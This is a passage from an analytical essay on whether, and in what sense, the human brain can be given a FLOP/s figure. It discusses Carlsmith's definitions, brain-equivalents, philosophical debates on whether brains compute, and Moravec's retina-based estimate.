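If only task performance counts, the brain's number is the fewest FLOP/s that would do everything it does, by any method. Carlsmith finds some support for reading Moravec and Kurzweil this way, though he says it isn't entirely clear what they had in mind. The concept is simple, but the number depends on the theoretical limits of efficient programming, and brains and existing programs give only indirect evidence of those limits. The concept can also underrate hardware. If a V100 chip is adding the numbers up to a billion one at a time, the same task could be done in three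 operations, so the chip would get too low a rating because its program is wasteful. A brain that uses wasteful methods would be underrated for the same reason.

Knowing the minimum number of FLOP/s also would not let people predict when human-level AI will arrive. If a task is possible with some number of FLOP/s, that means only that a sufficiently skilled programmer could get a computer of that speed to do it, and Carlsmith's example of such a programmer is a superintelligent alien.

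**Task performance in a brain-like way.** Requiring the program to work somewhat as the brain does excludes the alien's shortcuts and makes neuroscience more relevant. But it is hard to decide how brain-like the program must be. Carlsmith illustrates the problem by asking whether birds are "reasonably plane-like". A modeller could make the requirement precise by including neurons, their connections and their firing rates while leaving out ion channels, the tiny pores that let charged atoms into a cell, but others could ask why the line should go there.

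Requiring the program to use the brain's own algorithm, the series of steps by which it does a task, may not settle how many operations the program needs. Carlsmith tests this idea on a system that engineers understand completely, a 6502 microprocessor running the video game *Donkey Kong*. Someone trying to reproduce how the 6502 plays the game could simulate every transistor, simulate its logic gates (small groups of transistors), or keep the overall design and replace the circuit that adds numbers. Each copy follows the original at some level, and each needs a different amount of computing. If the microprocessor has no single correct algorithm, knowing more about the brain may not reveal one there either. Two of the experts he consulted, Rosa Cao and Chris Eliasmith, also thought that no one description of the brain's workings is privileged.

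Choosing the lowest level of detail doesn't help, because simulating every transistor in a V100 would take far more than the 10¹⁴ FLOP/s the chip itself performs. A very high level allows too much, because a program could divide its work between two halves, as the brain does between its hemispheres, and do everything within each half differently. Carlsmith cites estimates for brain simulation by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that run from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a coarse model to 10⁴³ for one that follows single molecules.

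Nick Beckstead, who commented on the study, proposed a stricter rule. Every state of the program must correspond to a state of the brain, and the program must move between its states as the brain moves between the corresponding ones. This excludes a program that copies only the brain's division into hemispheres. Carlsmith thinks a rule like this might work but worries that the result would depend on which steps count as basic, since nothing inside a basic step has to correspond to anything in the brain.

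Definitions based on **task performance by a system people could find** count only programs that some process could actually produce, such as human engineering, training with a given amount of data, or a search like evolution. Carlsmith prefers the version that counts the FLOP/s used by the first human-built system to match the brain, because it bears most directly on when such systems will arrive. But that number depends partly on what engineers know how to do. If they find a better training method next year, the brain's number falls even though brains haven't changed. The number may therefore be useful in a forecast, but it isn't a measurement of a brain.

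**Other analogies with computers.** Counting the operations in a brain requires choosing which events to count, and the choice affects the total because ion channels open far more often than spikes arrive at synapses. Counting the brain's arithmetic literally is also hard. A synapse may in effect add to a neuron's voltage, but other processes have no obvious counterpart in arithmetic, and a computer might need many FLOP to reproduce one of them. Carlsmith concludes that both approaches lead back to the question of what a model has to include.

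He finds it more promising to compare brains and computers by the FLOP/s required for the most demanding useful task that a perfect programmer could get each to do. For a V100, that number should be 10¹⁴, because even a perfect programmer can't get more out of the chip. To apply this measure to a brain, we first have to decide what counts as programming it. Teaching a person through speech and reading might count, and so might some direct changes to neurons. Rebuilding the brain into a different device shouldn't count, but it is hard to say exactly when reprogramming becomes rebuilding.

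Even with this concept, a capacity figure would give only an upper limit on what a brain could do. A brain with a capacity of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could do no task that needs more than 10¹⁵, but it could not necessarily do every task that needs less. It couldn't do long division at computer speed, for example. Engineers design general-purpose computers so that one capacity figure is a fair guide to how they will run many different programs. A brain's capacity, if someone managed to define it, would be a much poorer guide to what else the brain could do.

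Carlsmith found none of these concepts clearly best. He gave his detailed probabilities for a narrower question, how much computation would be needed to run a model with a unit for every neuron and synapse, each playing roughly the role its counterpart plays in the brain. His median answer was near 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but he warned that this was not the brain's "equivalent".

### Brain-equivalents as a rough unit

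Horsepower is useful as a rough unit, even though horses differ, because horses and steam engines could do the same work, such as pumping water from a mine, so one engine could replace a certain number of horses. A defender of the chart can argue that a brain-equivalent doesn't need to be exact either. But brain-equivalents aren't based on this kind of substitution, so whether the unit is good enough depends on how someone uses it.

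*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) uses brain-equivalents to describe how much computing a civilisation's energy supply could support. Sharma multiplies the available power by the share used for computing and by the number of FLOP per joule, then divides by 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, his figure for one brain. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts. If all of it went to computing at 10¹² FLOP per joule, it would support 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s, or 2 billion brain-equivalents. He calls the unit a "rough yardstick rather than a claim about minds".

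Some comparisons don't depend on how many operations per second we assign to a brain. A civilisation with 10¹⁶ watts could support 500 times as much computing as one with 2 × 10¹³ watts, whatever figure we choose, because dividing both totals by it leaves their ratio unchanged. In such comparisons, "brain-equivalent" is just a name for 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

In comparisons with people, the brain figure no longer cancels out. Sharma gives a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain, and elsewhere in the paper extends it to 10¹⁸. Within the narrower range, humanity's full energy supply would support from 200 million to 20 billion brain-equivalents. The world has about 8 billion people, so the same calculation can put machines far behind humanity or ahead of it. He also describes one brain-equivalent per person as "roughly one digital mind per inhabitant", which is a claim about minds and needs more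 support than a measure of computing speed can provide.

The range also reflects differences in what the estimates count. Sharma explains that the low figures count spikes crossing synapses, while higher ones add the processing in a neuron's branches and then slower chemical processes. He accepts that how much computation a brain does "has no canonical answer". Because the estimates count different things, their middle value isn't a sensible guess in the way it would be for several slightly different measurements of the same table.

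*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) estimates how many AI systems with stable goals, personalities and similar traits the world's hardware could run by dividing the available computing power by a figure for the brain's operations per second. In one example, the world has 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s in 2050 and uses 0.1% of it for such systems. If each system needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, that share could run 20,000 at once. Shiller's human-level benchmark, taken from Carlsmith, is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and using it instead would raise the number to 20 million.

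Shiller says that because brains don't do floating-point arithmetic, any figure for them requires a rough translation. His calculation doesn't need one, because it depends on how much computing a replacement would take, and the replacement does use floating-point arithmetic. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough for one system, the hardware can run at least 20 million of them, given the software and memory, and a more efficient program would raise that number. This supports his conclusion that computing power is unlikely to be the main limit on how many such systems exist. It doesn't predict how many there will be, since people could use the same hardware for one very large system or many small ones.

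The FLOP/s figure is harder to justify when Sharma uses it to say that the brain is 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude more efficient per joule than current AI hardware in sustained use. He calculates the brain's efficiency by dividing its supposed FLOP/s by its 20 watts. This treats the figure as a measure of the computing the brain itself does, although he introduced it as a unit of convenience.

The claim could be restated in terms of the power a computer would need to do the brain's work. At 10¹² FLOP per joule, a computer running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would draw 10,000 watts, 500 times as much as the brain. But the brain keeps that advantage only if no program can do the same work with much less computing. If 10¹³ FLOP/s were enough, the computer would draw 10 watts, half of what the brain uses. To show that brains must use less energy than such computers for the same work, Sharma would need to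 know the minimum amount of computing the work requires, and his sources don't provide it.

Other researchers state a rate for the brain itself. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives two estimates for the human brain under a single model. The first, based on the number of operations per neuron and the fastest rate at which a neuron can fire, is between 8.6 × 10¹⁶ and 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The second, based on an estimate of how much information the brain stores, is 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, more than three times the top of that range. An engineer could settle such a disagreement about a computer chip by running a program and timing it, but for a brain, someone would first have to show that there is a rate of floating-point operations to measure.

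## Whether the brain must be a computer for the comparison to hold

Many people object to putting brains on the chart because the brain isn't a computer. It has no master clock or installed program, and its signals aren't strings of zeros and ones. Even if all of this is true, it doesn't rule out every use of the chart, because estimating a replacement cost requires assuming much less about the brain than estimating how much computing it does.

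### Simulating a brain, computing and being digital

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), the philosopher John Searle separated the question of whether a digital computer can simulate the brain's operations from the question of whether the brain is itself a digital computer. Searle was a leading opponent of the idea that the mind is a program, but he thought a digital computer could obviously simulate the brain. A digital computer can simulate anything that someone can describe precisely enough as a series of steps, and he saw no more difficulty with brains than with the weather or the New York stock market.

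A third possibility is that the brain computes but isn't digital. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini argues in *Cognitive Science and the Different Kinds of Computation* that computation includes analog and other non-digital kinds.

The three readings of the chart need different claims to be true:

| Meaning of the brain mark | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Replacement cost | A computer of some practical speed can do what the brain does |
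| Computing done by the brain | The brain computes, in steps that someone can count |
| Crossing date | A computer can do what the brain does, and the hardware and software arrive on time |

Only the figure for the brain's own computing depends on the brain being a computer. Carlsmith says that his estimates don't assume the brain performs anything like floating-point operations, and he allows that it may do its tasks in some quite unfamiliar way.

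A digital brain would be the easiest kind to rate, because a digital machine moves through separate states and an observer could count each change of state. But the count would be in the brain's own kind of step, not in FLOP/s.

### The steam-engine governor

In the 1990s the philosopher Tim van Gelder used a part of the steam engine to argue that intelligent-looking behaviour doesn't need computation. An engine that drives a mill speeds up when workers disconnect a machine and slows down when they connect one. James Watt used a centrifugal governor to keep the speed steady. Its spindle turns with the flywheel and carries two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage from the arms partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the balls sink and the valve opens.

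Van Gelder contrasted Watt's governor with one that computes. A computing governor would measure the flywheel's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate a correction, adjust the valve and start again. Watt's governor has no such sequence. Its arm angle and the engine speed affect each other, and both change continuously.

A digital controller can nevertheless replace it. Suppose the controller reads the flywheel's speed 100 times a second. At each reading, it does the following:

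- It subtracts the speed from the target to get the error, adds the error to a running total, and subtracts the previous error from the new one (three operations).
- It multiplies each of these three results by a fixed number and adds the products to get a valve setting (five operations).
- It checks the setting against the valve's fully open and fully closed positions (two operations).

That makes ten operations per reading, or 1,000 per second. A heavy flywheel that turns once a second moves only 3.6 degrees between readings, so its speed can drift only slightly in that time. If we treat each operation as one instruction, the governor belongs at 0.001 MIPS on Moravec's chart, a factor of 1,000 below his insect.

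This figure is a good estimate of the computing needed to replace the governor. An engineer could use it to choose a chip, and could test it by fitting the chip to an engine. But it doesn't measure computing done by the governor, because it changes with the engineer's method while the governor stays the same. If the engineer takes 200 readings a second to be safe, the figure doubles. A cruder controller that takes 20 readings a second and does three operations on each needs only 60 operations per second. A simulation of the swinging arms, with 10,000 time steps a second and 50 operations per step, needs 500,000.

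Some philosophers argue that the governor does involve computation or representation. According to the psychologist François Tonneau, William Bechtel replied to van Gelder that the angle of the arms represents the flywheel's speed. If Bechtel is right, the governor may count as a simple analog computer. Either way, the chip that replaces it needs 1,000 operations per second, so an engineer can use that figure without settling the question.

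The brain is a harder case because nobody can describe its whole job in a sentence, as an engineer can for the governor. The governor example shows that a system that doesn't compute can still be rated by the computing power needed to replace it, but it doesn't help us find that figure for the brain.

### Van Gelder's dynamical view

Van Gelder proposed that people and animals are dynamical systems, meaning sets of quantities that change together over time according to how far apart their values are and how fast they are changing. One of his examples is Scott Kelso's work on finger movements. People who wag both index fingers slowly can keep them either in step or exactly out of step. As they speed up, fingers that were out of step fall into step.

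Kelso and his colleagues described this with one quantity, φ, the difference between the fingers' positions in their cycles. In its simplest form, the model is

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

The left side is the rate at which φ changes, and a and b are positive numbers that depend on the wagging speed. When the fingers move out of step, φ is half a cycle, or 180 degrees. A small deviation from that value changes at a rate proportional to a − 4b, so it shrinks as long as b is more than a/4. As people wag faster, b falls relative to a. Once b drops below a/4, small deviations grow and the out-of-step pattern becomes unstable. This change of pattern follows from the equation, without any instruction to the fingers to switch.

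Van Gelder holds that a model like this explains the behaviour better than a program would, because timing is part of the explanation. A program for a digital computer specifies which state follows which, but often not how long each takes.

His view is compatible with estimating how much computing would be needed to replace a brain, since researchers routinely solve such equations on digital computers. He describes the computer as a tool for studying the model and denies that it resembles the person being modelled. He also limits his hypothesis to people and other natural agents and takes no position on whether a digital computer could think. The dynamical view does count against the claim that the brain has its own rate of operations, because the equation contains no steps. A programmer introduces them by choosing how often to recalculate φ.

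### Searle's wall and Putnam's rock

Searle's objection is broader because it applies to computers as well as brains. A computer can use one voltage for 0 and another for 1, but the voltages are digits only because people treat them as digits, not because of anything in the physics. Engineers could also build the machine from water pipes or, as one philosopher suggested, from cats, mice and cheese, as long as someone could treat its states as symbols.

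He concluded that computation depends on an observer. He argued that a rock shaped like a chair functions as a chair only if someone uses it as one. Likewise, a pattern in the brain might match the steps of a program, but he denied that the match alone would make the brain run the program. He thought that visual systems don't compute the shapes of objects, just as nails don't compute how far to go into a board.

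On this view, the FLOP/s of a commercial chip also depend on observers. This matters little for the machine side of the chart, because the designers have stated which voltages stand for which digits and every buyer uses the same convention, but there is no such specification for the brain.

Searle made one exception, for a person who consciously follows the rules of long division. He thought the steps were real in that case, because the person's grasp of the rules explains what they do. On this view, the only computing a human does without an outside interpreter is the kind Moravec rates at less than one instruction per second, and his rating of 100 million MIPS for the brain would not measure that kind of computing.

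Searle also argued that the usual definition of computation makes it far too common. Under that definition, he said, a wall is running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because it contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must match the program's structure. Hilary Putnam had given a more detailed version of this argument in 1988. He claimed that every ordinary object implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) sets out Putnam's argument and answers it.

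His example is a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. We can divide a rock's history from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute stages. The rock never returns to exactly the same physical condition, because light and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly. We can therefore label all its conditions in the odd minutes "A" and all those in the even minutes "B". Under these labels, the rock goes through the same sequence as the machine, ABABABA.

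If this were enough for computing, we could assign a rock any speed we liked. Dividing seven minutes of the rock's existence into seven stages gives one step per minute. Dividing the same seven minutes into 420 billion stages gives a billion steps per second, which moves the rock up the chart by more than ten orders of magnitude even though it does nothing different.

Chalmers replies that a machine's rule specifies what would happen from any of its states, including states the machine never enters. Putnam's labels describe only what the rock did in those seven minutes. If a cloud had passed over at 12:03, the rock would have entered conditions that have no label.

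Chalmers then shows that this reply isn't enough for very simple automata. A rock with a reliable clock and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it satisfies the stricter test for implementing any machine that takes no input. Inputs make the test harder, but a device that records all its inputs can still pass too easily. In one of his examples, a machine tests whether each number it receives is prime, then outputs zero whatever the answer. A device that only outputs zero would count as implementing this machine if it had a dial and a record of its inputs.

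His solution is what he calls a combinatorial state automaton, whose state is a list of values, one for each part. To implement it, a physical system must have a separate region for every part, and each region must respond to the others as the rules say, for every combination of values. With only 100 parts that can each be on or off, there are about 10³⁰ combinations, so a rock won't meet this requirement by accident. The requirement concerns causes inside the system, so whether a system meets it doesn't depend on an observer.

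This is a strong answer to Putnam. Searle accepted that a tighter definition might exclude the wall, but thought computation would still depend on an interpreter. He and Chalmers could then agree about all the causes in a brain and disagree only about whether to call the pattern computation.

Chalmers's test doesn't guarantee that the pattern fixes a single number of steps, which would be enough to place the brain on the chart. The philosopher Oron Shagrir objects that one physical system can implement several automata at once. For example, a circuit whose output is high only when both inputs are high computes "and" if high voltage means 1, but "or" if high voltage means 0. Automata that describe the same system at different levels of detail can also take different numbers of steps, which leaves the brain with several rates.

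Mark Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's result. He argues that, over a limited time, any open physical system implements the trace of an automaton (the series of states it goes through on one run). This may matter for theories of consciousness, but a trace isn't enough to estimate a replacement cost. A list of Deep Blue's moves from one game reproduces that game's trace, but it is useless if the opponent plays differently.

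### Spikes as neither digits nor continuous signals

Piccinini and the biophysicist Sonya Bahar accept that the brain computes but think neural computation is a distinct kind. In *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* (2021), Piccinini defines it as the transformation of neural signals by rules that depend on features such as the frequency and timing of spikes, which other physical materials could also carry. Digestion wouldn't count as computation because it depends on the particular chemistry of food.

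A digital signal is a string of digits, in which both the kind of digit and its place matter. Changing the first digit of 4,182 to a 5 adds a thousand. A train of spikes doesn't usually behave like such a string, even though each spike resembles a digit in being all-or-nothing. If a neuron fires 41 times in a second instead of 40, the effect on the next cell is usually much the same. An analog signal, such as the voltage from a microphone, varies continuously. The rate of firing also varies by degrees, but it consists of separate spikes. Piccinini and Bahar conclude that typical neural signals are neither digital nor analog, and that neural computation needs its own mathematics.

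Their view supports the claim that brains compute, but it undermines counting spikes as the obvious way to measure how much they compute. A spike isn't an arithmetic operation, and its effect depends on when it arrives and what else is arriving.

Analog computers have the same problem, even when nobody doubts that they compute. In *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation*, Alistair Isaac argues that opponents of the computer model rely too heavily on simple devices like Watt's governor, and he offers the MONIAC as a better comparison. The economist Bill Phillips built it in 1949 to model the British economy with water flowing through pipes and tanks that stand for things like taxes and savings. Users open a valve and read the result from the water levels. The MONIAC solves equations, but it has no operations per second. Someone could count the operations a digital computer needs to solve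 the same equations to the same accuracy, but that would again measure the work needed to replace the machine.

So the brain could compute in the full sense and still have no figure of its own for the chart's vertical axis.

### Brette, Piekniewski and the word "computer"

In *Brains as computers*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette (2022) defines a computer as a programmable machine, whether electronic, analog or quantum. He asks who programs the brain. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield believed that a separate mind did. Scientists who reject such a mind often say that evolution programs the brain, or that the brain programs itself as it learns, but Brette regards both claims as metaphors.

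*The Brain, In Theory* (2026) argues that neither evolution nor learning programs the brain. Programming means giving a system instructions to achieve a goal. Evolution selects among random changes and has no goal, and the genome contains no list of synaptic strengths for it to edit. Learning changes synapses, but only in the ways that biological processes allow, so a cat can't program itself to play chess.

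Supporters of the view that the brain is a computer cite Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who showed that a network of simple on-off model neurons can carry out any logical function if someone chooses the right connections. Brette answers that loose transistors could also compute anything if someone wired them correctly, but a heap of them isn't a computer.

He treats whether the brain computes as a separate question, and he is also sceptical that it does. In a post from his series *What is computational neuroscience?*, he compares a row of dominoes with a tent. Someone might reasonably say that the falling dominoes follow an algorithm. Physics can describe exactly how the tent moves when someone pushes it, but this doesn't make the movement an algorithm, and an exact description of neurons wouldn't make them a program either.

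None of this rules out replacing the brain's work with a computer's. A computer can predict the tent's movement from the same physical description. Brette's argument does help explain why a brain's rating is a poor guide to what else it could do. Only programmable machines have the flexibility to take on other jobs, and his cat lacks it.

He goes too far, though, when he says that a person can't literally be a computer because people aren't programmable. Before electronic machines, "computer" was a job title for people who followed written procedures with pencil and paper. They were programmable in the relevant sense, although they were extremely slow.

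Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap, who both work on neuroscience and AI, argue that the dispute over whether the brain is a computer is largely about words. In their account, computer scientists use "computer" for any physical system that could in principle run any program. A brain qualifies because a person can carry out any program by hand, while a thrown ball does not because it can trace only its own path. Outside computer science, "computer" usually means a manufactured device that processes inputs in sequence, which a brain plainly is not. They recommend that researchers say which definition they are using and stop arguing.

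Their reply explains why intelligent people on both sides think the answer is obvious. It doesn't help place the brain on a chart, because universality doesn't determine a system's speed. It also doesn't answer Brette's question about what neurons are doing when nobody is working through a program.

Piekniewski, who also objected to Kurzweil's labels, doubts that the brain computes and prefers to call what it does "control". The word suits much of what animals do. A bee in a gust of wind, for example, has to keep correcting its flight, and a correct answer that arrives late is no use. But control doesn't rule out computing or a replacement cost. The digital governor controls an engine by doing arithmetic, and an autopilot controls an aircraft the same way. The word "control" does usefully add a deadline, since a controller has to keep up with the thing it controls.

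Brette also thinks "computation" is the wrong word, but he would not accept "control" as an improvement. *Brains beyond computers* (Brette, 2026) lists control with computation, code and optimisation among the engineering concepts that he thinks neuroscientists have wrongly imported into biology. He argues that engineers make machines for a purpose, using knowledge and planning, and that nobody engineered living things.

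### Continuous signals and noise

Other objections concern whether a computer can do what the brain does at all. If one of them were correct, it would also cast doubt on the replacement cost and the crossing dates.

Voltages in a neuron vary continuously, so an exact value could have infinitely many digits, but a digital computer stores only a limited number. If the brain's behaviour depended on all the digits, no digital computer could reproduce it.

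The usual reply is that noise makes most of the digits worthless. Molecules jostle at random, ion channels open and close at random, and synapses sometimes fail to release their chemical when a spike arrives. Claude Shannon worked out in the 1940s how much information a noisy continuous signal can carry:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second, and B is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies in the signal, in cycles per second. S is the signal power and N is the noise power. The formula applies to noise that is random and equally strong at every frequency in the range, which is only roughly true of noise in neurons.

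A signal with frequencies up to 100 cycles per second and a hundred times as much power as the noise has a capacity of 100 × log₂(101), or about 666 bits per second. Recording it takes 200 samples a second, so each sample carries about 3.3 bits, enough to distinguish roughly ten levels. If the noise were a hundred times weaker, the capacity would only double, to about 1,330 bits per second, and a sample could carry infinitely many useful digits only if there were no noise.

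An 8-bit number has 256 levels, far more than the ten in this example. A careful modeller would keep some spare bits, because rounding errors can build up over many steps and many weak signals can matter when a neuron adds them together. But the number of bits needed is still finite and probably modest. This would also lower the replacement cost, since chips do low-precision arithmetic much faster.

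If the brain is chaotic, as the weather is, a tiny rounding error could still grow until a simulated brain had a different thought from the original's. But the brain's own noise would have the same effect, and two runs of the same brain from nearly the same state would also drift apart. A replacement has to behave as well as the brain does, without necessarily repeating what a particular brain would have done. If randomness turns out to be useful to the brain, a computer can generate random numbers.

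Shannon's formula limits how much information a signal can carry, but it doesn't determine how much computation it takes to process that information. A computer might do one operation on those 666 bits or a billion. So the reply answers the objection that the brain's precision is infinite, but we can't use it to place the brain on the chart.

### The brain's dependence on the body

A brain works with a body. Hormones change its activity, muscles and joints help produce movement, and much of what it senses depends on how the animal has just moved. Engineers have built two-legged frames that walk down a gentle slope without a motor or computer, because the lengths and weights of the legs produce the gait. A robot with badly designed legs might need a lot of computing to walk just as well.

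The number of operations per second needed to replace a system therefore depends on what counts as part of its job. The controller that replaces Watt's governor needs 1,000 when it is attached to a real engine. Without an engine it has nothing to control, so running it alone would require simulating the engine too. If the simulation took 200 operations at each of 1,000 steps a second, the total would rise to 201,000 operations per second, nearly all of them for the engine.

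A brain mark is also incomplete without a description of what the computer connects to. A computer that controls a living or robotic body doesn't need to simulate the body's physics. A simulated person in a simulated world needs extra computing for the body and the world. For a task like Carlsmith's software problem, most of the body matters very little, and a text connection may be enough.

Some supporters of embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on the body and its surroundings, would object that the thinking system includes the body and part of the environment, so the brain has no separate job. Van Gelder similarly allows that the system behind a skill can extend beyond the person's body. If they are right, a better label for the mark than "the human brain" would be "the computing needed in place of a brain, given this body and this task". Such a figure could still exist,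 but it would vary with the body and the task, so one horizontal line couldn't show it.

### Penrose's claim that thought isn't computable

The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human understanding involves something no computer can do, however fast it is. His argument starts from a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem covers any system of axioms and rules that a machine could follow, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and that never proves a contradiction. For any such system, Gödel showed how to construct a true statement that the system can't prove. Penrose says mathematicians can see that the statement is true. If their reasoning were itself such a system, they could see the truth of something it can't prove, so he concludes that their reasoning isn't a computation.

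The argument's weak step is assuming that the mathematician knows the system is consistent, meaning free of contradictions. Gödel's statement is true only if the system is consistent. Mathematicians may have good reason to think a short list of axioms is consistent, but nobody could check this for a system complicated enough to describe a human mathematician, and human reasoning contains plenty of mistakes. The system can also prove that the statement is true if the system is consistent. So the theorem doesn't show that people can do anything a computer can't, and most logicians and computer scientists reject the argument.

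Penrose also needs a physical process that a computer can't simulate. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that quantum effects in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons, provide one. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 1999 that the quantum states involved would last no more than about 10⁻¹³ seconds, ten billion times shorter than a spike. Hameroff and his colleagues dispute his assumptions. Carlsmith leaves quantum effects out of his estimates.

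Important quantum effects in neurons wouldn't establish Penrose's conclusion, because an ordinary computer can calculate anything a quantum computer can, though it may need enormously more time. The FLOP/s needed to replace the brain could rise beyond anything practical, but there would still be a figure. His conclusion requires physics in the brain that no computation can reproduce, and accepted theories contain no known example there.

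If he were right, no interpretation of the brain's mark on the chart would hold for the abilities that depend on such a process. No number of operations per second would be enough to replace those abilities, the brain wouldn't produce them by computing, and faster machines would never match them. The one technical exception is a stored table of answers, which Carlsmith rules out. Because a human life is finite, such a table could in principle cover every series of inputs a person might receive, but it would be too large for any memory that could exist.

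## Estimating from what a piece of brain does

If a program does the job of one part of the brain, an engineer can find out how fast a computer must be to run it, then scale that speed up to the whole brain. Carlsmith calls this the functional method. It needs no theory of how neurons work, because the program only has to produce the same results. The engineer has to start with a part of the brain whose job somebody has already automated, and Moravec chose the retina.

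### From a million detections to 100 million MIPS

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its light-sensitive cells feed layers of intermediate cells, and these feed about a million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Neuroscientists understood it better than almost any other piece of brain, and Moravec had spent years writing robot-vision programs that did something similar. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, reached his figure in four steps:

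- Each ganglion cell reports on one patch of the image. It signals a difference in brightness from place to place (an edge) or from moment to moment (motion), so a million cells make a million detections per image.
- A robot-vision program takes about 100 instructions to make one detection, or 100 million for the image.
- The retina handles about ten images a second, which makes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
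- The brain's volume, 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times the retina's. Multiplying by that gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Ten images a second is roughly the rate at which people stop seeing separate pictures. As Carlsmith points out, Moravec acknowledged that people can still detect flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second, and using 50 would multiply the result by five. The 100 instructions came from Moravec's experience with robots. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, expected that part to be accurate.

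### How the choice of scale moves the mark

The last step matters far more, because there are several ways to compare the size of the brain with that of the retina. Moravec gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Carlsmith collected the other ratios below. Each estimate starts from the same 1,000 MIPS for the retina.

| Scaling by | Brain compared with retina | Whole brain, instructions per second |
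|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons | 1,000 | 10¹² |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10¹² |
| Weight | 75,000 | 7.5 × 10¹³ |
| Volume | 100,000 | 10¹⁴ |
| Number of synapses | 100,000 to 1 million | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |

Even the physical measurements are uncertain. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which makes its volume at most 0.05 cubic centimetres and the brain at least 30,000 times as large. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, whose figures Carlsmith cites, gives the retina an area of 25 square centimetres and a volume of 0.4 cubic centimetres. By his figures, the brain is only about 4,000 times as large as the retina by volume or weight, and both marks fall to about 4 × 10¹².

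Moravec has raised his estimate twice. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the early 1970s he compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits and got about 10¹² operations per second. For *Mind Children* (1988), he scaled up from the retina by neuron count and got 10¹³. For *Robot*, he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴.

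Carlsmith credits the volume ratio of 100,000 to Moravec's 1988 work, which would put the original estimate at 10¹⁴. But the sentence he quotes for it appears in Moravec (1998), *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, so the date is probably a mistake and 10¹³ is probably the right figure for the 1988 book. A plain neuron count doesn't quite give 10¹³, which requires a ratio of 10,000. Leaving out the light-sensitive cells, which are most of the retina's neurons, would bring the ratio close to 10,000.

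Scaling by volume also assumes that an average brain neuron does a hundred times as much work as a retinal one. A thousand MIPS shared among the retina's 100 million neurons is ten instructions per second each, while a hundred million MIPS shared among the brain's 100 billion neurons is a thousand each. In an exchange with Anders Sandberg, Moravec argued that evolution can replace one large neuron with several small ones using the same energy and materials, which makes the amount of tissue a better guide than the number of cells. Sandberg replied that the two tissues are built differently and under different constraints, and he preferred to count neurons.

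Scaling by weight and scaling by number of neurons can give very different estimates. The cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, has about 80% of the brain's neurons and 10% of its weight, while the cerebral cortex has most of the weight and fewer than 20% of the neurons. The cortex therefore needs eight times as much computing as the cerebellum if we scale by weight, but less than a quarter as much if we scale by neurons. Nobody has a program that does the whole job of either structure, so we can't yet tell which estimate is closer.

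### The chess check

Moravec offered one piece of outside support for his estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second for a whole human brain. Deep Blue played chess about as well as Kasparov with computing power equivalent to 3 million MIPS, around a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that a great player could apply his brain to the strange problems of chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, so the two figures seemed consistent.

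But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. The same reasoning would have required an efficiency of about 1/3 if the estimate for the brain had been 10¹³, or about 1/300 if it had been 10¹⁵, and either figure could have been made to sound reasonable.

Later programs also changed the comparison. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with a grandmaster-level result. It examined about 20,000 positions a second, compared with about 200 million for Deep Blue. The phone probably ran at less than 1,000 MIPS, so the same check would now put Kasparov's efficiency below 1/100,000. His brain hadn't changed, but programmers had found better ways to search, which showed that Deep Blue had been thousands of times faster than it needed to be.

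### What else the retina does

Neuroscientists have found that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion, so a program that does only those two things does not replace it. *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience* (Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues, 2019) describes several examples. If a light flashes regularly and then misses a flash, some ganglion cells fire a large burst at about the time the missing flash should have come. When a moving bar suddenly reverses, cells near the turning point respond much more strongly than they do to steady motion. The retina also compensates for its own delays, so the active cells keep pace with a moving bar instead of lagging behind it.

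Carlsmith adds that the retina adjusts to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day, although a spiking neuron's output varies only about a hundredfold. The list of known retinal functions is still growing. *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes*, published in 2024, reports a search for the coloured, moving patterns that most excite ganglion cells in mice. One result was the detector named in the title.

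Moravec's 1,000 MIPS is therefore an estimate of the computing needed for only part of the retina's work. It is unclear how much the rest would add, though one expert told Carlsmith that adjusting to light, for instance, would add little. To measure the total, researchers would need a program that does everything the retina does. The closest they have is a neural network that predicts what the ganglion cells will send to the brain.

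### Networks that predict the retina's output

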